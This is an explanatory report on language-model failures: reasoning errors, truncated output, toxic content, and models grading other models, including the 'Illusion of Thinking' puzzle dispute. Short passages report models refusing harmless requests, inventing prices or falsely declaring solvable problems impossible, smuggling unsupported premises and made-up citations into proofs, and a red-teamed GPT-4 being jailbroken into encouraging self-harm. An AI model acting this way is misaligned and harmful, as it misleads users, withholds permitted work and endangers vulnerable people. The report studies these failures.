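# How large language models fail in reasoning, output length and toxic content, and whether they can judge other outputs

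## How language models write, and how their failures are counted

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It uses the words so far to estimate which words are likely to come next, and by repeating that step it can answer a question, write code or draft a letter. OpenAI released GPT-4, a well-known early example, in March 2023. Researchers have since paid close attention to three kinds of failure: mistakes in reasoning, answers much shorter than the user asked for, and hateful, threatening or otherwise harmful text. Over the same period, developers began using language models to grade the output of other language models, since human graders are slow and expensive. A model can be a useful grader even if it has the same weaknesses as the model it grades, but assessing its grading requires some knowledge of how models write.

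### One token at a time

Models work in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English, a token is usually close to a whole word. Words in other languages are split into more tokens. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a 12-word German sentence.

When a user types a question, the software joins it to any earlier conversation and to the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), splits the combined text into tokens and runs them through a neural network. The network produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. This process is the same for every writing task.

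In the textbook's example, a model with a toy vocabulary of four words continues "So long and thanks for". It gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If the software picks "all", the model makes its next prediction from "So long and thanks for all". A model can write a correction later, but it can't change a token already in the text, so if it writes a wrong figure on line two, it generates line three from text that includes the error.

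How should the software pick? It could always take the most probable token, which is greedy decoding. Jurafsky and Martin object that this makes for generic and often repetitive text. It could draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, but the vocabulary has a long tail of odd tokens, each very unlikely, that together come up often enough to produce strange sentences. A common compromise is temperature, a number τ by which the software divides every score before computing the probabilities. If uᵢ is the score of token i, its probability is

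pᵢ = exp(uᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / τ)

At τ = 1 the probabilities don't change. At 0.5 the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95, which is nearly greedy. At 10 the four words are almost equally likely, with probabilities between 0.23 and 0.27. Because each answer is one draw from a distribution, someone testing a model can get a different answer each time from the same prompt.

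The vocabulary also contains a stop token, which marks the end of an answer. The model gives it a probability at every step, as it does for ordinary words, and the answer ends when the software draws it. Otherwise the model keeps writing until it reaches a limit. The provider sets an output cap, the largest number of tokens the model may write in one answer. Length is also limited by the context window, the number of tokens the model can take into account at once, including both prompt and answer. In current models the window is hundreds of thousands of tokens or more. An answer that hits the cap often breaks off in mid-sentence. An answer that ends on an early stop token can have a closing paragraph and look finished, even at a third of the length the user wanted.

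The probabilities a model assigns to tokens depend on its training, and this report distinguishes three types of model. A base model has learned only to predict the next token in a very large body of text, mostly from the web, and doesn't reliably do what a user asks. Jurafsky and Martin describe an early GPT model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. It produced "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old", which is a plausible next line in a list of exercises but doesn't answer the request.

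An instruction-tuned model has had two further rounds of training. In the first, it learns to predict good responses to tens or hundreds of thousands of sample instructions. In the second, it learns from pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected by a person or another model, and becomes more likely to produce the preferred kind. A reasoning model goes through one more stage, in which developers give it problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics or logic, and reward correct responses. The resulting model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. These steps are ordinary tokens generated in the same loop, so they take up room in the context window, and any of them can be wrong.

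### What counts as a failure

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), defines a reasoning failure as a response that departs significantly from "expected logical coherence, contextual relevance, or factual correctness". The definition is based only on the output, because models remain largely black boxes. It is broad enough to include factual mistakes that many people wouldn't call reasoning failures.

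Within it they separate poor performance from unstable performance. A model may do badly on a task, or it may do well until someone reorders the options in a multiple-choice question or changes the names in a word problem, and then get the answer wrong. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, describes the same problem with facts, where a model can be right in one wording of a question and wrong in another. Poor performance is easy to spot from a low score, but finding instability behind a good score requires varying the question.

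Song and colleagues then divide poor performance by its reach, which leaves three labels in all:

- A fundamental failure usually comes from the model's architecture and shows up across many tasks. One of their examples is the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" often fails to infer "B is A".
- An application-specific failure belongs to a particular domain where people expect competence, such as working out what another person believes.
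- A robustness failure is instability under changes that shouldn't matter.

The labels overlap, and Song and colleagues often apply two to the same failure. For example, they classify a model's sensitivity to the order of information as a fundamental failure that appears as a robustness problem.

According to the survey, research on failures typically starts with a simple test that a model fails and builds a larger evaluation around it. This method can establish that a weakness exists, but it is a poor way to learn how often the weakness will affect an ordinary user, because the researchers looked for questions that cause trouble. Many of the studies also used models from 2023 to 2025, so the categories of failure will probably stay useful longer than the specific results.

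A program can detect a length failure by counting words, as when a user asks for 5,000 words and receives 1,500. Harm is harder to define. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) defined harmful content as content that violates the company's policies or that may harm individuals, groups or society. The definition left out the context in which the text is used, although OpenAI acknowledged that context plays a key role in whether the text does harm.

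In the same document, OpenAI described much of what researchers later studied. GPT-4 was "not fully reliable", had a limited context window, invented facts and sometimes made simple reasoning errors that seemed inconsistent with its competence elsewhere. It could accept obviously false statements from a user, and it could be confidently wrong, without double-checking work where a mistake was likely. The base model's confidence generally matched its accuracy, but later training weakened that match.

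OpenAI reported that its tuned models could still give advice on committing crimes and could also refuse harmless requests. Testers who probed an early version of GPT-4 for harmful output got it to encourage self-harm, write hateful and harassing material, and produce content useful for planning violence. The released version wrote toxic text far less often than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, but "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's safety training, still worked.

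### Counting over repeated attempts

Because a model's answers vary between attempts, a careful evaluator runs each task several times and summarizes the results. This requires a rule for what counts as a success. Code can be scored mechanically, by counting a solution as correct if it passes a set of unit tests, which are small programs that check its behaviour. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) used this rule with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct.

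*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents, which are models that act by calling other software. It checks whether the shop's or airline's database is in the correct state at the end of a conversation and whether the agent gave the customer the necessary information. It also measures pass^k, the chance that all k attempts are correct.

The choice between the measures depends on the use. A programmer with good unit tests can generate ten versions of a function and keep whichever one passes, so pass@k measures how often the programmer will get a working function. An airline needs pass^k because its agent has to change the right flight every time.

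Suppose a model attempts one task five times and succeeds three times, and the evaluator wants the figures for k = 2. There are ten ways to choose two attempts out of five. Three of those pairs contain two successes, six contain one success and one failure, and one contains two failures. So pass@2 is 9/10 and pass^2 is 3/10, from the same five attempts. In general, for n attempts with c successes, and writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a,

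pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The evaluator computes both for each task and averages over tasks. At k = 1, both equal the plain success rate. Running only k attempts per task would give a noisy estimate of pass@k, so *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* drew 200 samples per problem to estimate pass@k for k up to 100.

Reporting both measures helps distinguish poor performance from instability. For example, two models could each have a success rate of 60%. The first always solves the same six tasks in ten and never solves the other four, so its pass@2 and pass^2 are both 0.6. The second has a 60% chance of solving each task on any attempt, so its pass@2 is 0.84 and its pass^2 is 0.36. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), a wide gap between the measures suggests that success depends heavily on chance. The paper also criticizes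 the many papers that report pass@1 alone, often from a single run, and notes that few state how many runs they used.

The formulas assume that the attempts are interchangeable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this holds when earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged. If an agent cancels an order on its first attempt, for example, it faces a different problem on its second unless somebody resets the database.

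The criterion for success can also be too generous. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent might reach the correct database state while breaking a rule, for instance by issuing a return before the customer has confirmed it. Another problem is that repeating an identical prompt tests only how results vary by chance, not how they vary with wording. Yao and colleagues' benchmark partly avoids this because another language model plays the customer and phrases the request differently from run to run.

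### Agreement beyond chance

No unit test can settle whether a summary is good or a joke is offensive. For outputs like these the evaluator needs a rater, human or machine, and some evidence that the rater agrees with people whose judgement counts. The simple percentage of matching labels flatters raters whenever one label is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa, which the statistician Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

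κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Say a person and a model each label 100 answers as toxic or not toxic, with these made-up results:

| | Model: toxic | Model: not toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Person: toxic | 5 | 5 |
| Person: not toxic | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90 answers, so observed agreement is 0.90. Each labels 10% of the answers "toxic". Two raters labeling at random at those rates would both choose "toxic" with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and both choose "not toxic" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so chance agreement is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A rater who marked every answer "not toxic" would also match the person on 90 answers, but chance agreement would then be 0.90 and kappa would be 0.

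A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance. There is no natural threshold between them for acceptable agreement. Researchers often describe ranges of kappa with terms like "moderate" and "substantial", which began as the opinion of two statisticians. Kappa also depends on how common each label is, so values from different datasets aren't directly comparable.

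Kappa matters here because of model judges, language models that grade or compare other models' outputs. Jurafsky and Martin give practical reasons for using them. Developers need to compare many slightly different versions of a system, people find the work tiresome, and reading abuse all day can harm human raters emotionally. They add that developers often check the judge against human experts on a small sample. OpenAI was already using GPT-4 to classify responses during GPT-4's own safety training.

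A model acting as a judge generates its verdict token by token, like any other answer, so the same three failures can affect its verdicts. To grade a proof, it has to follow the argument, and Song and colleagues report that models struggle to assess the reasoning in math word problems. When it compares two essays, the order in which they are presented can affect its choice. If it stops writing early, it may give a grade before it has worked through all the criteria. When checking for harmful text, a judge with the excessive caution that OpenAI described in GPT-4 could flag harmless answers, while one that is easy to jailbreak might approve harmful ones.

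Still, checking an answer can be easier than producing it, so a model that sometimes fails at a task may catch another model's failures at it. But if both models make the same mistakes, the judge will approve answers it should reject, and two judges that share these mistakes could have a kappa close to 1.

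## Errors that accumulate over many steps

A reasoning model may write hundreds of intermediate steps before it answers, and one wrong step can spoil the result. The simplest estimate of this risk assumes that every step is correct with the same probability p, that success on one step tells you nothing about the next, and that the model never repairs a mistake. The chance of getting all n steps right is then

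P(all n steps correct) = p^n

A model that gets 999 steps in 1,000 right (p = 0.999) completes 10 steps without a mistake 99% of the time, but 1,000 steps only about 37% of the time (0.999^1000). Reducing the error rate to one step in 10,000 raises that 37% to 90%.

Errors at different steps are probably not independent, because mistakes tend to cluster. Suppose a model makes no errors in half its runs, but in the other half it misinterprets something and errs on average once every 500 steps. Its average reliability is 99.9% per step, but it completes 57% of thousand-step tasks, compared with 37% if errors were independent, because the errors are concentrated in fewer runs.

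The assumption that models never correct themselves is also too strict. Reasoning models often recheck their work, and a model with p = 0.999 that caught nine in ten of its own errors would perform as if p were 0.9999. But later steps build on any error left uncorrected, so p could fall after the first one. The formula is best used as a baseline. If a model does much better or worse than p^n predicts, something other than a constant error rate is affecting its results.

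### Easy tasks made longer

Testing the effect of length requires tasks whose steps stay easy while their number grows. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, wrote programs that generate such problems at random, with settings that control how much work each one takes. There were four kinds:

- In the counting tasks, the model counts how often certain words, or a single letter, occur in a paragraph from Wikipedia.
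- In the logic tasks, it receives a formula built from "and", "or", "not" and similar operators. It either picks which of four true-or-false assignments makes the formula true, or picks the formula's negation from four options. Depth measures how many layers of operators the formula can have.
- The proof-tree tasks are word problems about people who own, give away, eat and swap apples. The model has to combine the statements in the right order, sometimes with irrelevant people and sentences mixed in.
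- In the travel tasks, it plans a route through a network of cities within a budget, visiting a required number of different cities.

They generally drew 20 problems for each setting. The table gives results for three of the models they tested: o1 (OpenAI's reasoning model from 2024), DeepSeek-R1 (a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025), and GPT-4o (which doesn't have the extra reasoning training). The logic scores are plain accuracy, and the others are pass@5.

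| Task and setting | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic evaluation, 16 propositions, depth 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Logic evaluation, 16 propositions, depth 12 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| Counting 1 word, paragraph of 50 words or more | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Counting 6 words, paragraph of 150 words or more | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Proof tree, 1 irrelevant person, no irrelevant sentences | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
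| Proof tree, 6 irrelevant people, 60 irrelevant sentences | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| Travel, 20 cities, 5 to visit | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| Travel, 20 cities, 8 to visit | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

On logic evaluation, o1 went from a perfect score at depth 4 to 0.73 at depth 8 and 0.35 at depth 12. Guessing among four options gives 0.25. With 20 formulas, a guesser would score 0.35 or better about one time in five, so o1's result at depth 12 is hard to tell apart from chance. (A score like 0.73 isn't possible with exactly 20 attempts, so some settings must have had more. With 40, the figure would be about one in ten.)

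Every model eventually failed as problems got longer, but the length at which this happened varied widely, and the strongest model often handled much longer problems than the others. For example, o1 counted six words almost perfectly in paragraphs where most models failed, and its accuracy fell below 40% only when the paragraphs had at least 2,000 words and it had to count three or more words.

Malek and colleagues attribute part of the decline to small errors accumulating. They also name several other causes, based on the models' written work and patterns in the scores.

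One problem is poor state tracking, where "state" means the information a model must keep up to date as it works. Counting six different words, for example, requires six running totals instead of one. In the apple problems, a sentence in which two people swap apples changes two totals at once. Long contexts cause a related problem, since a model can overlook a relevant sentence among dozens of irrelevant ones.

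Models also took shortcuts. On the logic tasks, they looked for quick ways to eliminate options, which works on small formulas but fails on large ones. On the travel tasks, they often tried a few routes and then declared the problem impossible, or invented prices that made a route fit the budget.

Models made copying errors when they carried part of a formula from one line to the next. When Malek and colleagues replaced single-letter variable names with random 20-character strings, models sometimes abbreviated the strings and lost track of which was which. The researchers also suggest that formulas with 8 distinct propositions are easier to miscopy than formulas with 16, because the same names recur in more places. The scores for o1 don't support this, since it did slightly better with 8 propositions than with 16 at both depth 8 and depth 12.

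Tokenization explains why counting letters was harder than counting words for nearly every model. A model receives "strawberry" as one or a few tokens, so it has no direct access to the individual letters. In paragraphs of at least 150 words, DeepSeek-R1 never counted a letter correctly in five attempts, and GPT-4o was correct 15% of the time. o1 had a perfect score, so tokenization doesn't make the task impossible.

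Models also did worse on unfamiliar material. Malek and colleagues report that models did best with single-letter variables, the usual style in textbooks, and worst with random strings. There were exceptions, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scored 0.82 with both at depth 12. In a separate test, they altered famous puzzles to make them trivial, and models often gave the answer to the original puzzle.

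These explanations are plausible, but the experiments don't separate them cleanly, because a longer paragraph adds steps, text to search and information to remember all at once.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known experiment on long tasks is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), which tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. It compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, V3. It also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per answer. The study analyzed 25 samples for each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move.

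On small puzzles, the ordinary models matched or outperformed the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models were more accurate. Past a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. Just before that point, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities" for planning.

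Most of the argument that followed concerned the Tower of Hanoi. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The goal is to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, you move the top n − 1 out of the way, move the largest, and then move the n − 1 back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the minimum for n disks is 2^n − 1.

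The models had to write out every move, so critics asked whether they had run out of tokens. Alex Lawsen raised this objection in a widely shared reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which estimated that a move takes about 10 tokens. The table applies that estimate to the 64,000-token budget and adds the p^n prediction for a model that gets 99.9% of moves right.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the answer | Share of budget | Chance of no error at p = 0.999 |
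|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 2% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% | 2% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% | 0.03% |

The answer stops fitting at 13 disks. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, assumed 8 tokens per move and reached the same threshold, since 8,191 moves would take 65,528 tokens. They add that the reasoning before the answer can take another 10,000 to 20,000 tokens, but a 12-disk answer would still fit.

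According to Shojaee and colleagues, reasoning models began to fail far below the 13-disk limit, at 7 or 8 disks, where the list of moves takes up 2% to 4% of the budget. Khan and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that the limit matches the reported failures. Lawsen first put the limit at 6 or 7 disks by assuming that models rewrite the whole list at every step of their reasoning. Readers pointed out that models don't do this, and Lawsen concedes in the corrected version that accuracy collapses "well before" the limit.

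Lawsen then suggested another explanation, that models stop early because they treat a long answer as impractical. In one replication posted on Twitter, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran only a few trials. The test shows that the models knew the method, which is a standard programming exercise, but not that they could carry it out by hand.

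The AI system Claude Opus wrote most of Lawsen's reply. The news site The Decoder reports that Lawsen meant it as a joke and that readers mistook it for a serious rebuttal. Malek and colleagues also call it a joke, but accept that some of its criticisms are correct.

The clearest of those flaws was in the river-crossing puzzle, where pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues included such cases and marked the models wrong for failing to solve them.

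#### The evidence that survives

In a revised version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the river-crossing cases with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi cases with more than 12 disks. Most of the original result remains. Models failed even at river crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, and at a checkers puzzle that takes 24 moves. Both answers are far shorter than the token limit.

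The first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255 with 8 disks, and within the first 100 of roughly 1,000 moves with about 10 disks. The lists contained illegal moves near the start, whereas a model that ran out of room or stopped to save space would have left a correct but unfinished list.

Another objection was that random sampling would eventually produce a bad token in any long answer. Shojaee and colleagues reran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, so that it always chose the most probable token. The model still collapsed, at 8 disks. With ordinary sampling it did slightly better, solving 18.2% of 8-disk puzzles and collapsing at 9.

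This rules out random sampling as the main cause but not accumulated error, because a model's most probable token can also be wrong. DeepSeek-R1's results are close to what p^n predicts. If it solves 18.2% of 8-disk puzzles, which take 255 moves, then p is about 0.993. At the same p, it would solve 43% of 7-disk puzzles and 3% of 9-disk puzzles, and the latter is less than one success in 25 samples on average. Each added disk roughly squares the chance of success, so a small, constant error rate looks like a sudden collapse when plotted against the number of disks.

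*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) provides more evidence that errors accumulate. Models had to write the first c moves of a 10-disk puzzle with shuffled disk labels, so that a memorized solution wouldn't help. Accuracy collapsed as c grew, and the curve fitted a formula for many small random errors adding up. The paper concludes that the collapse isn't a failure of reasoning.

A single error rate can't explain all the results, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the 5-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, almost every time but failed the 11-move river crossing, so its moves must have been far less reliable in the river crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger river-crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the model had seen few examples in training. They also found that Claude's first mistake came before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10 disks. If the chance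 of a mistake were the same at every move, the first mistake would tend to come at about the same point regardless of the number of disks.

When Shojaee and colleagues put the full procedure for the tower and checkers puzzles in the prompt, accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. This is perhaps the most informative result, and together with Lawsen's programming test it suggests that the models had the right method but couldn't apply it correctly for long enough.

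Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether that counts as a failure of reasoning. Khan and colleagues say it doesn't, because a sensible problem-solver would write a program. When they let o4-mini, another OpenAI reasoning model, run Python, it solved a river crossing with 20 pairs and a four-person boat. Its first plan failed in its own simulation, so it switched to one that worked. Without Python, the same model failed at five pairs with a three-person boat and sometimes called solvable puzzles "logically impossible". GPT-4o, also with Python, ran a flawed plan on the 20-pair puzzle and didn't detect that the result was invalid.

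Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to measure how well models follow a chain of logical steps, and that a program would follow those steps for the model. Both positions are reasonable, and letting the model write code makes sense when someone needs the puzzle solved. But many long tasks, such as following a legal argument or checking a proof written in ordinary English, don't reduce to a short program, so the model's performance without code matters more for them.

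The wider claim about "generalizable" reasoning is harder to defend. Lawrence Chan, in *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* (2025), accuses the Apple researchers of passing over mundane explanations in favour of a more exciting hypothesis. One such explanation is a steady rate of execution errors, and Khan and colleagues point out that the Apple researchers never compared their results with that baseline.

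#### Replications and newer models

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the output-length explanation in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the tower puzzle a few moves at a time, with each new prompt starting from the position it had reached. Each answer was short, but the model still failed consistently from about 8 disks, with 10 trials at each size. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse. They began to struggle at 4 disks and often moved the same disks back and forth, following the rules but getting no closer to the goal.

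The group concluded that the model failed more because of the tower's structure than because of the output's length. Their experiment is evidence against the output cap as the cause, but weaker evidence against accumulated error, because the model still had to get all 255 moves right, however many prompts they were spread over.

On river crossing, the replication reversed the original finding. When tested only on solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably handled 100 pairs in a four-person boat, which takes up to 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs in a three-person boat. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues attribute this to the smaller puzzles having very few valid solutions, while a larger boat allows many. The number of steps is therefore a poor guide to difficulty unless the steps are comparable. The same model could write 200 correct moves in one puzzle and fail at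 255 in another.

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) tested a newer group of six models on nine kinds of puzzle at increasing levels of difficulty. Most of the models dated from the second half of 2025, and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet was included for comparison.

On the Tower of Hanoi, every model solved levels 1 and 2, but at level 4 only Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2 still succeeded, while the others, including GPT-5 Pro, failed. On river crossing, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro remained stable throughout, while the other four models often failed from level 2 upwards. GPT-5 Pro lasted longest on the checkers puzzle. Across all nine puzzles, GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of cases and Gemini 3 Pro Preview more than 70%.

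Utsho and colleagues interpret the sudden drops as a sign of brittle pattern-matching, because genuine step-by-step reasoning would decline gradually. That inference doesn't hold for the tower puzzle, where, as they note, accuracy will fall sharply as disks are added if each move has the same probability of success. The earlier argument about length also applies to their scoring. They record a "collapse" whenever a model produces no complete, readable answer within its token budget, so some collapses could be answers that were too long. The results do establish that by early 2026 the better models could solve harder versions of several puzzles than earlier models could, though their accuracy still collapsed beyond some level of difficulty.

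### Early mistakes and lasting uncertainty

Some failures don't fit the p^n model, which treats every step as equally likely to go wrong. In these, the language model takes a wrong approach near the start and then follows it consistently. Shojaee and colleagues saw this in Claude's written reasoning. On puzzles too hard for it, Claude often settled on an early wrong solution and used its remaining tokens on it. On easy puzzles, it wasted tokens exploring wrong solutions after finding the right one early.

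In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of these patterns in models' next-token probabilities. They measured how uncertain a model was about the next token at every position in its reasoning, using entropy among other measures. Entropy is zero when a single token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. They trained a simple classifier to predict from these measurements whether the final answer would be wrong.

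They gave the classifier the first 128 tokens of the reasoning, then the first 256, and so on up to 2,048, and compared its performance on each portion with its performance on the whole text. If it predicted failure best from an early portion, they called the pattern committed failure, meaning that the model had already fixed on a wrong path and the later tokens only added noise. If it predicted best from the whole text, they called it persistent uncertainty, meaning that the model never settled on a path and every further token added some information.

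Of 23 pairings of a model with a test in mathematics, science or programming, 14 showed the committed pattern and 9 the persistent one. The same model can show different patterns on different tests. GPT-4o, for example, showed persistent uncertainty on competition mathematics and a weak form of commitment on graduate-level science questions.

Thoria and colleagues report that their predictions held in 20 of the 23 cases, including all 14 committed ones. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because they classed a case as committed only if an early portion had outperformed the whole text, which is also what they predicted for it. The early portion's average advantage was also small, at 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their results make two patterns plausible, but many cases lie close to the border between them.

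Developers often guard against errors by majority voting, which means sampling several answers to the same question and keeping the most frequent one. Voting works well if the model makes different mistakes each time, because the votes for wrong answers are then split. If the model makes the same early mistake every time, the wrong answer wins the vote, and the agreement makes it look reliable.

Thoria and colleagues tested voting with 15 answers per question on three models, one of which showed the committed pattern. For all three, disagreement between answers predicted failure much better than uncertainty within a single answer, with scores of about 0.78 and 0.42. Combining the two signals worked slightly better, but with only 198 questions the gain could be chance. Voting misses mistakes that a model repeats across its answers, but in this small test it was still useful even for the model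 expected to be most affected.

### Unproved premises in mathematical proofs

In a mathematical proof, an early commitment can be a false statement that the model presents as common knowledge. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, call this "premise smuggling". They studied questions from First Proof, a set of ten problems that arose in mathematicians' own research and whose answers had not been public. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from 2025, wrote eight proofs across three of the questions. All eight were wrong, and each relied on at least one important claim that the model had neither proved nor supported with a source.

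One question, from the mathematician Martin Hairer, is whether a certain shift of the Φ⁴₃ measure, a probability distribution from quantum field theory, is equivalent to the original. Two distributions are equivalent if they agree on which events have probability zero. The correct answer is no, because the two are mutually singular, which means that each gives all its probability to a set of outcomes that has probability zero under the other.

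Gemini answered yes in all three attempts. In one, it wrote that the Φ⁴₃ measure is equivalent to a simpler distribution, the Gaussian free field, and called this "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". The claim is false in three dimensions, and the question was designed to test this point. The rest of the proof follows correctly from the false claim, so a higher p on the later steps wouldn't have made the proof correct.

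Banerjee and Bhattacharjee extracted 22 citations from the eight proofs and matched 16 to real papers. Their checks on the other six were inconclusive, and they confirmed no fabrications. Developers often try to prevent mathematical errors by connecting the model to a library of published papers so that it doesn't invent sources, but this wouldn't have been enough for these proofs.

Invented sources are still a problem in other models. *QED* (2026), which describes a system that writes proofs for open problems, reports that a "high percentage" of citations in research-level proofs by Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.5 contained some error when no separate program checked them. The errors included made-up theorems and real papers that didn't contain the result. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee suggest that stronger models may cite a specific theorem where weaker ones use a phrase like "standard result".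 They add that their sample of three questions and one model is too small to tell. The verdicts on the premises also come from a single manual audit.

They also tried to detect smuggled premises automatically. A program searched the proofs for phrases such as "well-known", "standard argument" and "clearly", and a second language model judged whether each flagged sentence made an important claim without support. All five sentences the judge confirmed were real cases, but they came from only four of the eight proofs. In the other four, the model used no telltale phrase and applied a real theorem or a familiar formula where its conditions didn't hold. To catch that, a checker has to know the conditions and compare them with the problem.

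## Errors from familiar patterns that no longer fit

Models also misapply familiar methods to problems far easier than research mathematics. If hundreds of web pages give the same solution to a riddle, a model is likely to repeat that solution when a prompt resembles the riddle, even if the user has altered a detail that changes the answer.

A model may answer the original riddle correctly by working it out or by reproducing a familiar answer. To tell which, experimenters change the problem so that the familiar answer is wrong. A model that works from the prompt should answer differently, while one that relies on resemblance to the original will tend to repeat the old answer. Experimenters also need to check that the model can solve the new kind of problem at all, because otherwise a wrong answer is weak evidence that it relied on resemblance.

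### Famous puzzles made trivial

Besides generating counting and logic tasks, Malek and colleagues built a dataset called UNPUZZLES from 97 well-known puzzles and brainteasers. They edited each one by hand, changing as little of the text as possible, to make the answer obvious. An unpuzzle is therefore much easier than its original, whereas many other tests change names or numbers but keep the difficulty the same.

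One of the original problems is about an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. Can all the chameleons end up the same colour?

The chameleons can't all become the same colour. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the third by 2, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by 3. If every chameleon ended up maroon, the purple and yellow counts would both be 0, so their difference would be 0 too. That is only possible if the difference starts at a multiple of 3. The same applies to the other colours, and the starting differences are 2, 2 and 4, none of which is a multiple of 3.

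The unpuzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Each purple one can meet a yellow one, and after 15 meetings all 47 are maroon.

OpenAI's o1 correctly answered "yes", but its reasoning was flawed. It used the kind of remainder argument that solves the original puzzle, found that this didn't rule out an all-maroon island, and concluded that one was possible. Such an argument can only show that an outcome is impossible, and o1 gave no sequence of meetings that would produce an all-maroon island.

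Human graders marked the answers of ten models, and all ten did worse on the unpuzzles than on the originals. The score of o3, a later OpenAI reasoning model, fell from 87.6% to 74.2%, and GPT-4o's fell from 75.3% to 19.6%. (The paper's prose puts the smallest and largest drops at 9.1 and 54 points, but its table of scores gives 13.4 for o3 and 61.9 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.)

The graders also found steps or assumptions carried over from the original puzzle in 76 of GPT-4o's 97 answers and 38 of o1's. Of o1's 39 wrong answers, 32 contained such material, so recall probably played a part in most of its errors. In 22 of the 39, the solution was almost identical to the original puzzle's.

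To test whether the models were simply bad at the easier problems, Malek and colleagues took 64 unpuzzles with short answers and had o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite each one with a new setting and vocabulary but the same logic. The researchers checked and corrected the results. The chameleons, for example, became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and when fans of two teams meet, both switch to the third team. The text no longer looks like the famous puzzle. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on these 64 items for five of the nine models tested.

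| Model | Original puzzle | Unpuzzle | Unpuzzle in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

All nine models did better in the new setting. GPT-4o solved about 12 more problems even though the logic hadn't changed, so the familiar wording must have caused many of its errors. o1 regained only 9 of the 27 points it had lost. It may still have matched the version with football fans to the familiar puzzle, or it may overcomplicate easy questions in general. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

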